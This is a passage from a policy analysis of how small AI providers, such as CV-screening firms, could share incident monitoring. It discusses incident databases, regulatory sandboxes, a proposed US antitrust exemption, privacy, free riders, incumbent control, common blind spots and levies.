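| COSMIC | MAS | MAS, with six banks as co-developers | Not yet included |

The monitoring systems that best cover small firms get their data from others, such as insurers, hospitals or pilots. The bank ventures, by contrast, needed firms to join and trust one another. In CV screening, a registry that collected results from employers would automatically cover a 20-person provider, whereas a group formed by providers might never invite it to join.

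TMNL and COSMIC are also imperfect evidence on costs, since their main purpose was to catch more criminals. A bank that receives warnings from five others may have more to investigate than before.

### What AI companies can share so far

Common formats for incident reports have made some progress. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, published a reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. Regulators don't have to adopt it, and the European Commission has drafted its own form. The AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs, collects cases largely from news reports, and anyone can search it for free. A CV-screening company can use it to learn how other hiring tools have failed, but news reports rarely give the technical cause, which the company would need to check its own product.

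Governments are opening reporting channels too. California's Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports from frontier developers and the public, and must publish anonymized summaries from 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point where companies could report cyber incidents and data breaches under several EU laws at once. If it also took reports under the AI Act, a small provider with a fault in four countries could file one report instead of four.

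Some tools are free. ROOST, a nonprofit, develops open-source software to detect and review harmful content online. It launched in February 2025 with more than $27 million in funding and with Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox among its partners. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, which runs tests on language models. Neither comes with ready-made tests for hiring bias. A firm also needs someone to run a free tool. If that takes a tenth of the time of an engineer who costs €100,000 a year, the firm still spends €10,000 a year.

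The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A small company that builds on one of their models doesn't take part, but it benefits if the model's developer fixes a flaw that another member reported.

EU law is more generous to small firms in its *regulatory sandboxes*, where a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. SMEs get priority and normally pay nothing. A provider that follows the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaking the AI Act, though it remains liable for any harm. Sandboxes mostly help before release, but a company could use one to check whether its monitoring plan is good enough. The EU also co-funds testing facilities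 for AI in farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. The company with the X-ray software could use one, but CV screening falls outside all four sectors.

### Antitrust law and the Banks-Schiff bill

Competitors that discuss faults and jointly delay products may break antitrust law, which forbids them to fix prices or restrict output. A 2015 law already lets American companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would extend it through fiscal 2035, according to ArcaMax. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a similar exemption for AI in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Its House version had nine cosponsors from both parties, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

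The bill would allow companies to exchange information, software, data and staff to deal with certain security risks. It would also allow them to agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, if they first told the Justice Department in writing about the risk and the planned restriction. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

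The list of risks reflects national security concerns, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control. Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. Hiring bias isn't on the list, so the exemption wouldn't protect a pool of CV-screening companies. They may not need the exemption to share test CVs, since sharing them hardly threatens competition. A joint decision to withdraw a feature would be riskier.

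Firms of any size could use the exemption, but it has fixed costs. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, though the bill's definition of that phrase allows an insubstantial part to serve other purposes. A company that receives information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it. Google, which Capitol Releases lists among the bill's supporters, can meet these conditions more easily than a start-up.

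For small competitors, the clause on delays matters more than the one on information. The bill says its information-sharing exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, but it doesn't repeat that list for agreements to delay AI. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies couldn't prove their purpose, or if the agreement would probably increase overall security risks. Competitors could also sue over conduct outside the exemption. But the government would have to keep the notices secret, so a start-up might not learn that its largest rivals had agreed to withhold a model it planned to build on. Sacks's warning about a cartel is more persuasive against the clause on delays than against shared incident reports.

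### Keeping secrets

A firm that reports a fault to a shared database may reveal a weakness to its competitors, and perhaps its customers' personal data. Privacy also troubled TMNL's critics. Sharing between private companies is still under development in most countries, according to *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026), a report by FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The Dutch data protection authority now wants a mandatory evaluation of the wider sharing that the new EU rules bring (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP*, 2026). In the United States, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry criticism of the data-sharing requirements in the draft Great American AI Act.

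Sentinel's method avoids much of the problem. A shared team could send each provider a program that compares applicants' scores by age, and collect only the averages, so that no applicant's CV leaves the company. This works less well for the smallest firms. If a tool ranked only three applicants over 60 last month, their average score reveals a good deal about each of them. Removing the company's name from a report may not hide its identity either, because others in the business would know who makes software for recruiting Estonian nurses.

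A legal basis and a trusted operator can reduce the remaining risk, and COSMIC had both when it started. Banks have also been willing to combine data for narrower purposes. MAS (2026) announced a trial that combines data from five banks to build better scam-detection models.

### Free riders and incumbents

If anyone can download a test suite, nobody has to help pay for it. This suits small firms as long as someone else pays, but every firm may wait for another to do so. In the example with the €600,000 team, the 50 firms would together avoid €3 million of duplicated work, but no single firm would spend €600,000 to save €60,000. A compulsory fee or public funding solves this.

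A firm could also read about other members' incidents and report none of its own. The organizers could limit access to members that contribute, but a provider with 50 customers may go years without a serious incident, so the organizers would have to accept test results or reports of near misses instead. Incident reports that the law already requires could supply the database with information without such a rule, if authorities were allowed to share the technical lessons.

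Control by incumbents is harder to prevent, because large firms have the staff to sit on committees and the data that makes sharing worthwhile. A multinational could push for a log format that its own products already use, so that only its rivals had to change theirs. Singapore's new taskforce on cyber risks from AI includes three large banks, the stock exchange and two providers of payment and banking services, according to Sumsub (2026). Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered an independent regulator that would vet AI models "with industry input". Small firms could be at a disadvantage if that input came mainly from large companies.

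Public ownership is only a partial answer, since the regulator owns COSMIC and it still began with the six large banks. Members could get one vote each, but a multinational that pays 95 percent of the cost is unlikely to accept 2 percent of the votes. More realistic safeguards are published admission rules, a right for any firm to join at cost, and a veto for small members over changes to the technical format.

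### Shared blind spots and false comfort

Suppose every bias test has a 10 percent chance of missing a certain fault. If 50 providers write their own tests, and the tests fail independently, on average 45 find the fault and can warn the other five. If all 50 use the same test, the average is still 45, but there is a 10 percent chance that every provider misses the fault and none can warn the others. A published test suite also lets developers tune their products to pass it.

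Providers can limit both problems by sharing their test results while each running some different tests. The organizers can also keep part of the shared suite private and replace that part every year. A small firm would gain most from a shared basic suite plus a few tests for its own customers, which is roughly what it could afford.

Firms may also become careless when someone else is monitoring for faults. Suppose a provider finds 80 of every 100 faults on its own and a shared system independently finds 60. Together they find 92. If the provider relaxes and finds only 50, the total is 80, the same as before the shared system existed, so the system has saved money without making anyone safer. If the provider stops looking altogether, the total falls to 60. Whether providers reduce their own monitoring depends largely on who is liable for missed faults, which is a good reason to leave legal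 responsibility with the provider.

The opposite mistake is to react too strongly to a shared warning. Someone quoted by The Edge Singapore says that a bank shouldn't drop a customer solely because of information from COSMIC, even if the customer is on its watchlist. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS also wants to avoid undue "de-risking", in which banks turn away whole groups of customers to be safe. Employers might treat AI suppliers the same way, and a small provider could lose most of its customers over a single report before anyone had established the cause.

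### Subsidies and levies

A government could instead pay small firms to do their own monitoring. In the example, covering the €60,000 of common work at each of the 49 small firms would cost €2.94 million a year, almost five times as much as the expensive team. The firms would keep their independence, and their tests would miss different problems. But they would repeat one another's work, and vendors of compliance software might raise their prices once the government was paying.

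Subsidies are better suited to costs that firms can't pool. Covering the remaining €40,000 at all 49 firms would cost €1.96 million a year. A flat grant would work better than reimbursement, because a firm that found a cheaper way to monitor could keep the difference.

A levy on large firms could pay for both. In the example, 0.27 percent of the multinational's revenue would cover the €600,000 team and all 49 grants. The multinational would pass some of that on to its customers. Charging the levy only on revenue above a threshold would avoid a sudden jump in cost for firms that cross it.

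In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that a tax on the AI sector would provide a steady income for the monitoring, auditing and expertise that oversight depends on and governments struggle to pay for. Even small firms can often handle a new tax without hiring a compliance team, since they already file tax returns. In the United States, tax laws can also pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

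Faivre and Cen also list drawbacks of taxation: AI activity is hard to define and measure, the burden may fall on someone other than the intended taxpayer, and companies can move their computing elsewhere. They consider discrimination a poor candidate for taxation because it violates people's rights. That objection is strong against a tax that lets firms pay to keep using biased hiring tools, but much weaker against a levy that funds monitoring, since the ban on discrimination would remain in force.

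Recent proposals in Congress would raise money from technology companies for purposes other than shared monitoring. According to Faivre and Cen, Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund, and Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Australia's joint replacement registry is closer to what small AI providers would need. Implant companies must pay for it regardless of its findings, and surgeons decide what to publish.
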